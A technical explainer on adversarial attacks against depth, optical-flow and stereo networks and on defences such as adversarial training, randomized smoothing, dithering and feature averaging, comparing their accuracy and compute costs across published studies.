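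$$g_t = \mu\, g_{t-1} + \frac{\nabla_I L}{\|\nabla_I L\|_1},\qquad \eta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t),\ -\varepsilon,\ \varepsilon\big)$$

Here μ is the momentum, which is 0.47 in their settings. The previous gradient therefore counts for 47 per cent as much as the current one, the one before it for 22 per cent and the one before that for 10 per cent. If the scaled gradient at one pixel value is 1 in the first two steps and −0.4 in the third, I-FGSM would reverse direction at the third step, but MI-FGSM would continue because its running sum is still positive at 0.47 × 1.47 − 0.4 = 0.29. If the third gradient were −0.8, both attacks would reverse direction.

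The two attacks share the same bounds, step size and access to the network. They differ only when the gradient changes sign weakly, so it isn't surprising that a network hardened against one also withstood the other. MI-FGSM was probably somewhat stronger against PWC-Net, since the error axis in that plot reaches 140 pixels, compared with 120 for I-FGSM, but the axes for RAFT and Robust FlowNetC are the same for both attacks. The result shows that the networks' robustness wasn't specific to one update rule, but not that they would resist an attack with another goal.

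Both test attacks also used the fixed step size that made the training attack crude at ε = 0.002, so the robustness measured at that strength may be too high.

A more demanding test would push the hardened networks towards a chosen flow, such as zero or the reverse of the true motion. Schrodi and colleagues ran targeted attacks, but only on the networks before hardening. The L2 attack from Schmalfuss and colleagues would also be a good test, because its norm and optimiser differ from those used in training. CosPGD, which weights pixels differently, is a less obvious choice because its softmax is poorly suited to flow.

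### What a proof would have to show

An attack that moves a depth estimate by 1.53 metres proves that the worst case is at least that bad. Even if many attacks fail, a better one might succeed. A certified defence has a proven upper limit on the effect of any attack within a given bound. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Schrodi and colleagues give such a limit for their networks.

Certified defences against patches often rely on class labels. According to the BadPart study, PatchCleanser slides a mask over every position in the image and checks for changes in the predicted class, which reveal where a patch may be. A depth network doesn't predict classes, and its estimates change a little whenever a mask hides part of the scene, so a defender would have to decide how large a change is suspicious. The mask also hides the surface under the patch, and the network would have to infer the depth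 there from the surroundings.

For perturbations with a limited L2 size, random noise offers a way to prove a limit on a numerical output. The defender runs the network on many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and takes the median estimate at each pixel. If an attacker changes the image by an L2 size of at most r, the noisy copies come from a slightly shifted distribution. An event that had a probability of 50 per cent before the shift can have a probability of at most Φ(r/σ) after it, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The median under attack, m(x + η), therefore stays between two percentiles of the clean estimates:

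$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x)\ \le\ m(x+\eta)\ \le\ q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x)$$

With σ = 0.1 and r = 0.05, the bounds on the median are the 31st and 69th percentiles of the predictions. If the network puts a car below 13.6 metres on 31 per cent of the noisy copies and above 14.5 metres on another 31 per cent, no perturbation of size r can move the median outside 13.6 to 14.5 metres. The defender has to estimate the percentiles from a finite number of copies, which makes the range a little wider.

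The guarantee holds for any network, but only for tiny changes. The weakest L2 attack in Cheng and colleagues' tests had a size of 8, which is 80 times σ in this example, so the two percentiles are practically 0 and 100 and the limit is useless. Raising σ to 8 would make the limit meaningful, but noise that strong would hide an image whose values run from 0 to 1. Changing a single pixel from black to white in all three colour channels already has an L2 size of 1.7, so a printed patch far exceeds any limit this method can prove at a usable noise level.

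## What does the training cost in ordinary accuracy and computing time?

Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. In the experiments described so far, the increase in error ranged from almost none for the best depth networks to nearly 100% for RAFT, though the researchers call the loss of accuracy small in both cases. Adversarial training of a depth network took about ten hours on one graphics card.

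### Clean error before and after hardening

The table gives the error of three networks on clean images, before and after adversarial training. For Monodepth2 and DepthHints, the training used L0 perturbations, and the table gives the mean absolute depth error (ABSE) on KITTI's Eigen split. For RAFT, the training used L∞ noise, and the table gives the end-point error (EPE) on KITTI 2015.

| Network | Training | Before | After | Change |
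|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | Photometric error, fine-tuned | 2.125 m | 2.160 m | +1.6% |
| Monodepth2 | Photometric error, from scratch | 2.125 m | 2.468 m | +16% |
| Monodepth2 | Pseudo-labels | 2.125 m | 2.162 m | +1.7% |
| Monodepth2 | Contrastive | 2.125 m | 3.218 m | +51% |
| DepthHints | Photometric error, fine-tuned | 2.021 m | 2.123 m | +5.0% |
| DepthHints | Pseudo-labels | 2.021 m | 2.015 m | −0.3% |
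| DepthHints | Contrastive | 2.021 m | 3.626 m | +79% |
| RAFT | L∞ noise, ε = 0.002 | 5.47 px | 5.96 px | +9% |
| RAFT | L∞ noise, ε = 0.005 | 5.47 px | 7.13 px | +30% |
| RAFT | L∞ noise, ε = 0.01 | 5.47 px | 8.96 px | +64% |
| RAFT | L∞ noise, ε = 0.02 | 5.47 px | 10.15 px | +86% |

Cheng and colleagues also report the root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight. For Monodepth2 hardened with the photometric error, it rose 4.1 per cent, from 4.631 to 4.819 metres, more than twice the percentage rise in ABSE. The mean relative error fell slightly, from 0.106 to 0.105. These changes suggest that the hardened network became a little worse on distant pixels and a little better on near ones, which is preferable for a car.

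Hardening raised DepthHints' error by 5 per cent, which cancelled its advantage over Monodepth2. Its ABSE and its share of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth (0.877) then matched those of the unhardened Monodepth2. DepthHints' advantage comes from depth suggestions produced by stereo matching, and Cheng and colleagues use Monodepth2's photometric error in their experiments. If the hardening left out those suggestions, fine-tuning would pull DepthHints towards Monodepth2's solution. Training on pseudo-labels avoids this because the labels are DepthHints' own estimates on clean images.

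Contrastive training alone made Monodepth2 noticeably less accurate, but adding the photometric error brought its ABSE down to 2.172 metres, only 2 per cent above the original model's.

Differences of 1 or 2 per cent are hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues give one figure per network, with no spread over repeated training runs. They also give no result for fine-tuning on clean images alone, so the attack may not have caused the whole 1.6 per cent rise. Removing training images in which the pasted car covered something that should have been in front of it halved the rise, giving an ABSE of 2.141 metres.

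### Where "little negative effect" holds

Schrodi and colleagues write that adversarial training has "little negative effect" on flow networks, except for Robust FlowNetC. This description fits RAFT trained at ε = 0.002, where the EPE rose by 9 per cent, but not at ε = 0.02, where it rose by 86 per cent. Training at 0.002 preserved more of RAFT's accuracy but gave no significant protection against attacks at 0.02.

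Image classifiers show the same trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a training method with an adjustable margin and tests it on CIFAR10. With a small margin, the classifier kept almost all of its clean accuracy but lost much of the robustness.

RAFT probably lost more accuracy than the table suggests. Its starting weights came from training without KITTI images, so ordinary fine-tuning on KITTI should have made it more accurate there. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (2024), a benchmark of flow networks on corrupted images, reports that ordinary fine-tuning cut SEA-RAFT's clean EPE from 3.8 to 1.7 pixels. The same proportional gain would have lowered RAFT's EPE to about 2.4 pixels, and the hardened versions' EPE would be 2.5 to 4 times as high. Schrodi and colleagues used few images and no other augmentation,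 so RAFT's gain might have been smaller.

The same fine-tuning made SEA-RAFT more sensitive to bad weather. Its corruption score under simulated snow rose from 14.0 to 43.6 (lower is better). So gains in a flow network's clean accuracy can come with lower robustness, even to corruptions that aren't adversarial.

For stereo networks, Wong and colleagues found essentially no change in clean error after training at ε = 0.002 and a rise of "≈0.4%" at ε = 0.02. This most likely means 0.4 percentage points, because they measure error as a percentage of wrong pixels and a relative rise of 0.4 per cent would be too small to see in their plots. The original networks got 1.15 to 3.27 per cent of pixels wrong, so a rise of 0.4 points would be a relative increase of about 12 per cent for PSMNet, 30 per cent for AANet and 35 per cent for DeepPruner.

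Their measure also misses small losses in accuracy. With the 0.54-metre camera spacing and 720-pixel focal length used earlier, underestimating disparity by 2.9 pixels places a car at 38.6 metres instead of 30, but KITTI still counts those pixels as correct.

### What an average over KITTI can hide

Suppose a car 10 metres away covers 3 per cent of the scored pixels, about its share of the image. If the whole 0.035-metre rise in Monodepth2's mean error came from that car, the error on the car would have grown by 1.2 metres. The corresponding figure for DepthHints is 3.4 metres. These are extreme cases, but the error on the car could have grown even more if the error on the rest of the street fell. In Zhao and colleagues' pictures, the hardened network does misjudge cars without a patch.

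Average error can also hide how sensitive flow networks are to particular imaging conditions. *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness* (2024) tested FlowNetC, PWC-Net and RAFT on rendered scenes and found similar average EPEs, between 10.3 and 10.7 pixels. But the estimated effect of single imaging factors on the EPE ranged from about −20 to +58, and noise and defocus were by far the most harmful.

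### Why did the depth networks lose so little?

Wong and colleagues attribute their small losses in accuracy to the geometry of two views. They name monocular depth as a task where robustness does reduce accuracy, because a single image doesn't determine distance.

The later results showed the opposite pattern. Monocular depth networks lost 2 to 5 per cent with the photometric error. Stereo networks lost perhaps 12 to 35 per cent at the strongest noise, and RAFT, which matches two frames explicitly, lost up to 86 per cent. The percentages are only roughly comparable because the error measures differ, but geometry alone seems unlikely to explain this order. How each group trained its networks probably matters more.

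Cheng and colleagues altered only the pasted car, which fills roughly 3 to 12 per cent of the image at 5 to 10 metres. The L0 attack changes a tenth of the car's pixels, so around 99 per cent of each training image was unchanged. Schrodi and colleagues changed every pixel of both frames, though they also trained on an unaltered copy of each pair. The difference in how much of the image was altered would explain why L∞ training at ε = 0.1 raised Monodepth2's error by only 2 per cent, while noise 50 times weaker raised RAFT's by 9 per cent. Cheng and colleagues also hardened a network without a pasted car, which could have tested this explanation, but they published only its results under attack.

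The length of training also affects ordinary accuracy. Fine-tuning Monodepth2 for three epochs at a low learning rate reduced accuracy by 1.6 per cent, while training it from scratch for 20 epochs reduced accuracy by 16 per cent but made it more robust. Some of that gap may come from the training data, because the published weights were trained on both stereo pairs and video, while the adversarial training used only stereo pairs.

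Even short fine-tuning can cause a large loss of ordinary accuracy. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studies networks that recognise a location from a street photograph, scored by how often the best match is correct. After three epochs of plain adversarial training, two such networks had lost 9.5 and 6.9 percentage points on clean images. With the paper's own method, ARAFT, they lost 2.2 and 1.4 points. Plain training eventually made the networks more robust than ARAFT did, but by then they had lost 13 to 14 points.

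### Is the conflict unavoidable?

There are two proposed explanations for the loss of accuracy, and they lead to different expectations about whether better training could remove it. The first is that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites Tsipras and colleagues, who showed that the two are incompatible for certain kinds of data, and Ilyas and colleagues, who attribute the loss to features that help on clean images but fail under small perturbations. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) cites an opposing view from Nakkiran, who argues that the loss arises because the network is too simple to be both accurate and robust.

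Adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean images in a way that more data or a larger network would not fix. Suppose two photographs show plain walls, one 10 metres away and the other 12, and no pixel value differs between them by more than ε. An attacker can then turn either photograph into the other. A network that answers 10 and 12 is exactly right on the clean images but wrong by 2 metres under attack. A network that answers 11 for both is wrong by 1 metre with or without an attack. Adversarial training leads to the second network because its error under attack is smaller.

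If the photographs instead differ by a little more than ε, but less than 2ε, the attacker can no longer turn one into the other, but can turn both into the same image in between. A network that answers 10 and 12 for the photographs, and 11 for every image the attacker can reach from both, has no clean error and is wrong by 1 metre under attack. A network that always answers 11 does no better under attack, so robustness doesn't require giving up clean accuracy here. However, the network has to be flexible enough to change its answer by a metre over a tiny change in the image. A linear model often can't do that, which is why the accuracy loss in the earlier linear regression example remains even with unlimited data.

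Photographs of different scenes almost always differ somewhere by more than 5 of 255 steps in pixel value, if only because of camera noise. An attacker limited to ε = 0.02, or about 5 steps, can rarely turn one real photograph into another, so RAFT's 86 per cent loss seems to come more from poor training, on 194 frame pairs, than from an unavoidable trade-off. This reasoning doesn't extend to printed patches, which can cover up the evidence that distinguishes two scenes.

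Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prove that the lowest error any method can guarantee under attack depends on the size of the perturbation and on how smoothly the correct answer varies with the input. Depth is a difficult case because the correct answer can jump from 7 metres to 50 between neighbouring pixels at the outline of a car.

The example also shows why training should include clean images. When the two networks do equally well under attack, only clean images can make the training loss lower for the accurate one. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) varied the share of clean images used to train classifiers. A larger share raised clean accuracy on CIFAR10 from 92.1 to 92.8 per cent for one network and from 94.2 to 94.6 per cent for another. Accuracy under the strongest attack rose for the smaller network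 and fell for the larger.

In practice, hardened classifiers are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares the two. On ImageNet, hardened models were 50 to 84 per cent accurate on clean images, against 93.6 per cent for the reference model, and a substantial gap remained between networks with the same architecture. Some methods for narrowing the gap add a separate term for clean images to the loss, as Yao and colleagues did for depth. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains on images altered just enough to fool the network instead of on worst-case ones.

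### What the loss does to a robot

A few per cent of extra error may be harmless or may cause a crash, depending on how a machine uses the estimate. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested this with networks that steer a simulated car by estimating the road's curvature from a camera image. They trained the networks using I-FGSM, with perturbation limits from 0 to 8 out of 255. Most of the normally trained networks completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road. No network trained at the larger limits drove safely, and adversarial training did particular harm in autumn scenes, which were not in the training data.

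Across 456 models and three tasks, Lechner and colleagues concluded that the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. But one of their gesture recognisers, a large vision transformer, improved on both measures when they trained it on strong attacks while also disturbing its weights. It scored 88.9 per cent on new images, compared with 85.9 after normal training, and its accuracy under attack rose from 21 to 90 per cent. A much smaller network with normal training was still the most accurate on clean images, at 94.1 per cent. The transformer's result fits Nakkiran's view that robust networks need more capacity.

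Later work on robot arms found much smaller losses in performance. In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) worked on OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements. They trained its image encoder to resist adversarial patches covering 5 per cent of the image. Half of the training loss kept the encoder's output on clean images close to the original encoder's, and the other half pulled its output on patched images towards the same target. In simulation, the failure rate without an attack changed by between −4.1 and +5.3 points across four sets of tasks, and they reported an average rise of 1.6 points. Under their patch attack, the failure rate fell from 100 per cent to between 39 and 91 per cent.

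Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026, *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*) applied this defence to three robot models, whose success rates without an attack fell by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. On one set of tasks, patches in both camera views cut the original model's success rate to 22 per cent. Hardening restored it to 96 per cent, or 85 per cent when the attacker optimised new patches against the hardened model. The researchers also ran trials on a real arm, but reported success without an attack only for the original models.

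These robot studies resemble Cheng and colleagues' method more than Lechner and colleagues'. Both altered a small part of the image, started from a trained network, and used a clean reference to anchor the training. Plausibly, this method, more than the task, keeps the loss in ordinary performance small. Results from a simulated robot arm may not carry over to a car in traffic, however. *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports better resilience in simulated driving, including to natural corruption, but its abstract gives no figure for ordinary driving.

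### Computing time

Each step of an attack needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, about the same work as one ordinary training step. Training with a separate ten-step attack on every image would therefore take about eleven times as long.

Cheng and colleagues trained Monodepth2 from scratch for 20 epochs in about 70 hours and fine-tuned it for three epochs in about 10 hours, both on one Nvidia RTX A6000 card. Training from scratch reduced accuracy on clean images ten times as much as fine-tuning did. Their L∞ attacks took ten steps, each on a batch of 12 images, while the network trained on batches of 32. If each training batch shared one altered picture of the car, the attack needed 120 image passes for every 32 in training, which would make the whole process a little under five times as long as ordinary training.

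Wong and colleagues computed the perturbations for their stereo networks only once because recomputing them throughout training would have been slow. On an older graphics card, FGSM took 0.87 seconds per image pair and 40-step I-FGSM took 29.7 seconds. Perturbing their 160 training pairs once with FGSM takes a little over two minutes. Recomputing the perturbations in each of the 150 epochs would take almost six hours with FGSM and more than eight days with I-FGSM.

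Schrodi and colleagues recomputed their attacks over 30,000 training steps but do not report how long this took. If they used 40 attack steps, as Wong and colleagues did, the attacks alone required 1.2 million passes per network.

An adversarially trained network runs as fast as the original because training changes only its weights. But a defence that cleans each image with a diffusion model adds computation for every frame.

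A company with several networks might not have to harden each one from scratch. For each of two tasks, Zhang and colleagues subtracted a robot model's original weights from its hardened weights. They averaged the two differences, multiplied the average by about 1.35, and added the result to a model trained for a third task. That model then succeeded in 95 per cent of attacked trials, compared with 96 per cent when it was instead adversarially trained for 50,000 steps, and its success rate without attacks stayed at 97.2 per cent. Multiplying the average by 2 cut success without attacks to 86.4 per cent and also made the model less robust. The models have to share an architecture and a starting point. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Schrodi and colleagues tried to reuse their hardening in this way.

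## Does the method carry over to today's large pretrained models?

Nobody appears to have published an adversarially trained version of a current large depth or flow model. The closest result is from *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks*, a 2024 study that adversarially trained a large image encoder and then attached a depth head to it. The training removed most of the damage from attacks on the encoder's features, but little from attacks on the depth estimate. In July 2024, Zhao and colleagues knew of only one line of work on defending monocular depth networks, by Cheng and colleagues on Monodepth2 and similar small networks.

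### A shared encoder and a small head

Current depth models start from an encoder that has learned general image features from a huge collection of pictures. *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (2026), a survey, lists DINOv2, DINOv3 and the image generator Stable Diffusion as typical starting points, which developers then fine-tune on images with known depth. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are vision transformers, which cut an image into small squares and compute a list of features for each. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million images without labels.

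A developer can also freeze the encoder, so its weights don't change, and train only a small head that turns features into depth. In *DINOv2* (2023), one such head is a single linear layer that assigns each position to one of 256 depth ranges. With frozen encoders, *DINOv3* (2025) reports an RMSE of 2.346 metres on KITTI, compared with 2.624 metres for DINOv2.

Flow models have begun to use the same parts. Chanda and Kumar take features from a frozen DINOv2 and a frozen Depth Anything V2, and train only the layers that combine and match those features. *WAFT* (Wang and Deng, 2025) drops the correlation layer. Its network shifts the second frame's features by the current flow estimate and compares the two frames position by position. It ranked first on the Spring, Sintel and KITTI benchmarks at the time. Schrodi and colleagues identified the correlation layer as the source of FlowNetC's weakness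 against patches, so WAFT may avoid that failure, but this would need testing.

Sharing an encoder helps the attacker, because anyone can download DINOv2 and compute a perturbation that distorts its features without knowing which head a product uses. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found that such attacks carry over to several tasks at once.

Large models that use several views are vulnerable too. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack on VGGT, which estimates depth, camera positions and a 3D point cloud from a set of images. Using one perturbation for all scenes worked poorly, and optimising a new one for each scene was slow, so the researchers trained a generator that produces a matching perturbation for every view in one pass. They describe their study as the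 first of adversarial examples for VGGT, and it does not include a hardened version of the model.

### Which part should the training change?

Training only the head changes the pretrained model least. The head can learn to rely less on fragile features, but if a perturbation has already made a near car's features look like those of a distant one, the head can't recover the difference.

Training the encoder protects every head attached to it, but it also changes the features those heads expect. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compared adversarial training of the whole model with training of the encoder alone, using an encoder that turns images into sequences of codes. Training the whole model for classification gave the best accuracy on that task, with and without attacks, but clean performance fell severely when the researchers put the trained encoder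 back into a larger model for other tasks. Training the encoder alone, without labels, preserved more of its general usefulness. A carmaker that uses a model only for depth could accept this specialisation, so training the whole model on a depth loss would make sense.

### What should the attacked estimate match?

A large model is a better source of pseudo-labels than the network's own output. *Depth Anything V2* (2024) uses a large teacher model to train smaller students. With the giant DINOv2 encoder, 94.7 per cent of pixels on KITTI were within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, compared with 93.7 per cent for the next size down. An adversarially trained student that learned from the giant model would copy slightly fewer mistakes than one that learned from its own predictions.

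Many of these models estimate relative depth, so the overall scale of their output is arbitrary. If a car is 10 metres away and a wall 40, outputs of 1 and 4 are as good as 10 and 40. According to the survey, developers train such models with losses that ignore scale. An attack that doubled every depth would therefore not raise the loss, but one that changed only the car's depth from 1 to 2 would. The photometric error needs a definite scale, so the training program would first have to fit one to each image.

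### The attack has to go through the frozen part

Ordinary training takes little compute when the encoder is frozen. If the images don't change between epochs, the program can run the encoder once per image, store the features and train the head on them. An attack changes the image at every step, so it can't use stored features. Computing its gradient also requires backpropagating through the whole encoder, even if the encoder's weights aren't updated.

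If a developer trains a head for 20 epochs with a ten-step attack, each image needs ten forward and ten backward passes through the encoder per epoch, plus a forward pass for the finished attack. That makes 420 encoder passes per image, compared with one for ordinary training on stored features.

The encoders are also large. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) lists DINOv3 depth models with 120 and 342 million parameters, and the largest DINOv3 encoder has 7 billion. A generator like that of Song and colleagues could replace the repeated steps with one pass. But theirs took about 20 days to train on one graphics card against a model with fixed weights, and adversarial training would have to keep updating the generator as the model's weights changed.

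### The closest experiment

The 2024 study used DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, with a mid-sized vision transformer. It hardened the encoder with an existing method called DeACL, which needs neither labels nor a depth head:

$$L = d\big(f_R(x),\, f(x)\big) + \gamma\, d\big(f_R(x'),\, f_R(x)\big), \qquad \gamma = 2$$

Here f is the original encoder, f_R is the one in training, x is an image and x′ is its attacked version. d uses cosine similarity to measure how different two sets of features are. The first term keeps the clean features close to the original ones, and the second keeps the attacked features close to the clean ones.

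The researchers fine-tuned the encoder for 100 epochs on ImageNet photographs with an L∞ bound of 4/255. They then trained linear depth heads and tested them on the indoor scenes of NYU Depth V2. They used two test attacks, each with 20 steps and a bound of 8/255. The feature attack moves the encoder's output as far as possible, and the depth attack raises the loss of the final depth map. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

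| Encoder | Clean | Feature attack | Depth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, small | 0.49 | 1.54 | 2.60 |
| DINOv2, medium | 0.46 | 1.29 | 2.74 |
| DINO, medium | 0.61 | 1.28 | 1.79 |
| DINO, medium, hardened | 0.68 | 0.92 | 1.71 |

Hardening cut the rise in error under the feature attack from 0.67 metres to 0.24. Under the depth attack, the rise fell only from 1.18 metres to 1.03. Clean error increased by 11 per cent. Nearly all the benefit came in roughly the first ten epochs, so longer training wouldn't have closed the gap.

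Features can become more stable without protecting the depth estimate. Suppose a head computes depth as 3a + 0.1b from two features. The feature attack moves b by 2, which changes the depth by only 0.2 metres. The depth attack moves a by 0.5, which changes it by 1.5 metres. If training halves the movement of b but doesn't change the movement of a, the features look much more stable, but the depth attack works as well as before.

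Harmless changes to an image are not optimized to find such directions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied ordinary edits such as compression, blur and noise to images for CLIP and DINOv2. The depth error grew roughly in proportion to the change in the features. Feature stability is therefore a useful guide to robustness against compression or noise, but a poor one against an attacker who can use the head's gradients.

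The experiment also had fixable weaknesses. Its training attack was half as strong as the test attacks. According to the study, the attack used the original encoder's gradients, so it didn't adapt as the weights changed. Training on fixed perturbations left Wong and colleagues' stereo networks much more vulnerable to new ones.

The training images may also matter. In the study's classification tests, hardening raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 0 to 23 per cent on a dataset drawn from ImageNet, but only to 2 or 3 per cent on two others. An encoder for cars might gain more from training on street scenes. The researchers suggest adding adversarial training for each intended task, which for depth would mean attacking the depth map.

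### Dithering the image

Other researchers leave the encoder unchanged and clean up its input. *Dithering Defense* argues that adversarial training doesn't suit models with frozen encoders, because the same encoder serves many tasks. Its method applies the dithering step described earlier, which rounds each colour channel to a few levels, and then optionally blurs the image to smooth the resulting dots.

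The tests used the small DINOv2 encoder on NYU scenes, with 50 attack steps and a bound of 3/255. One attack, PGD, directly targeted the RMSE. Another, the Structure Invariant Attack (SIA), averages gradients over randomly resized, flipped and rotated versions of the image so that the perturbation survives processing. In the informed version, the attacker also knew about the dithering. The table gives the RMSE in metres.

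| Defence | Clean | PGD | SIA | Informed SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 6.41 | 4.11 | – |
| Blur only | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Dithering, 4 levels | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Dithering, 3 levels | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Dithering, 3 levels, and blur | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Diffusion model, strong noise | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

These results are far better than any of DeACL's, and dithering to three levels lowers clean accuracy by only 7 per cent. With the blur, clean accuracy falls by 24 per cent. But blur alone gives most of the protection, which suggests that the perturbations were mainly fine detail. An attacker could respond with coarser patterns.

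The informed attack probably didn't force that response. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the attacker dithers the image and ignores the rounding when computing gradients. The study tested five settings for the number of levels, dithering either at every step or at random in half of the steps, and reported the worst result. Its description of this attack includes the dithering but not the blur, although a blur is easy to differentiate exactly.

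The approximate gradients also look unreliable. When the attacker dithered at every step, even the undefended classifier was 91.6 per cent accurate, compared with 0.4 per cent under ordinary SIA. The informed attack on the combined defence did slightly less damage than the uninformed one (0.79 metres against 0.80), so the true worst case is at least 0.80 metres.

### Averaging shifted copies

*Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* instead changes how the encoder is used. The method makes copies of the image shifted by a few pixels in each direction, runs the encoder on each copy, shifts the features back and averages them. With shifts of up to 3 pixels, this takes 49 copies. Real structure in the image lines up again when the features are shifted back, while the distortions caused by the attack differ from copy to copy and partly cancel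 in the average.

For flow, the researchers applied the averaging to RAFT's feature extractor and tested it on the DAVIS video collection. They attacked the first frame with FGSM and ten-step PGD at a bound of 10/256. The averaging recovered at most 29.2 per cent of the accuracy lost to the attack. It recovered 7.5 per cent under simulated snow and 3.7 per cent under simulated rain. The researchers plot the end-point errors without giving the figures, and their table of clean accuracy covers only image classifiers.

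The flow attack wasn't adaptive. The researchers attacked the averaging itself only in classification, where the attack took eight times as long to compute and lowered accuracy from 55.2 to 52.4 per cent. They consider such attacks impractical because memory use rose from 0.35 to 10.6 gigabytes for one image. Many graphics cards have that much memory, and an attacker could also process the copies one at a time.

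The depth results for this method are hard to rely on because averaging was tested only against a weak attack. With a medium DINOv2 encoder on NYU, PGD raised the RMSE from 0.396 metres to 0.645, and averaging brought it down to 0.564. With the large encoder, averaging recovered only 7 per cent of the lost accuracy. The PGD attack had a bound of 8/255 but did much less harm than the 2024 study's attack with the same bound, which raised the error of a similar model to 2.74 metres. In the dithering tests, an attack with a bound of only 3/255 produced an error of 6.41 metres.

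The closest to a direct comparison between averaging shifted copies and adversarial training is in stereo, where both have results for PSMNet on KITTI under FGSM at ε = 0.02. Without a defence, 97.3 per cent of pixels were wrong. Averaging 25 shifted copies lowered this to 94.6 per cent, while the adversarial fine-tuning by Wong and colleagues lowered it to 13.8 per cent, even with new perturbations. Averaging did reduce the mean error from 14.8 pixels to 9.2, and it needs no training data.

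A developer could also combine adversarial training with the averaging. On CIFAR10 photographs, adding the averaging to an adversarially trained classifier raised its accuracy under a strong set of attacks from 44.1 to 49.8 per cent. Neither Cheng and colleagues' hardened depth networks nor Schrodi and colleagues' flow networks have been tested with the averaging added.

### Using attacks to improve accuracy in new places

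Adversarial examples can also help a depth model adjust to unfamiliar surroundings. *ETA* (Chung, Park and colleagues, 2025) addresses depth completion, which combines a camera image with scattered distance measurements to produce a full depth map. It applies FGSM to both inputs to make a trained model produce bad depth maps, then trains a second network to score each region of a depth map from 0 for reliable to 1 for wrong.

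When the depth model is used in a new place, a small added layer adjusts to lower those scores while keeping the estimates close to the measured points. This improved on the previous best method by an average of 10.2 per cent across three indoor datasets and 6.9 per cent across three outdoor ones. The scoring network works only with the depth model whose mistakes it was trained on, so each new depth model needs its own scoring network.
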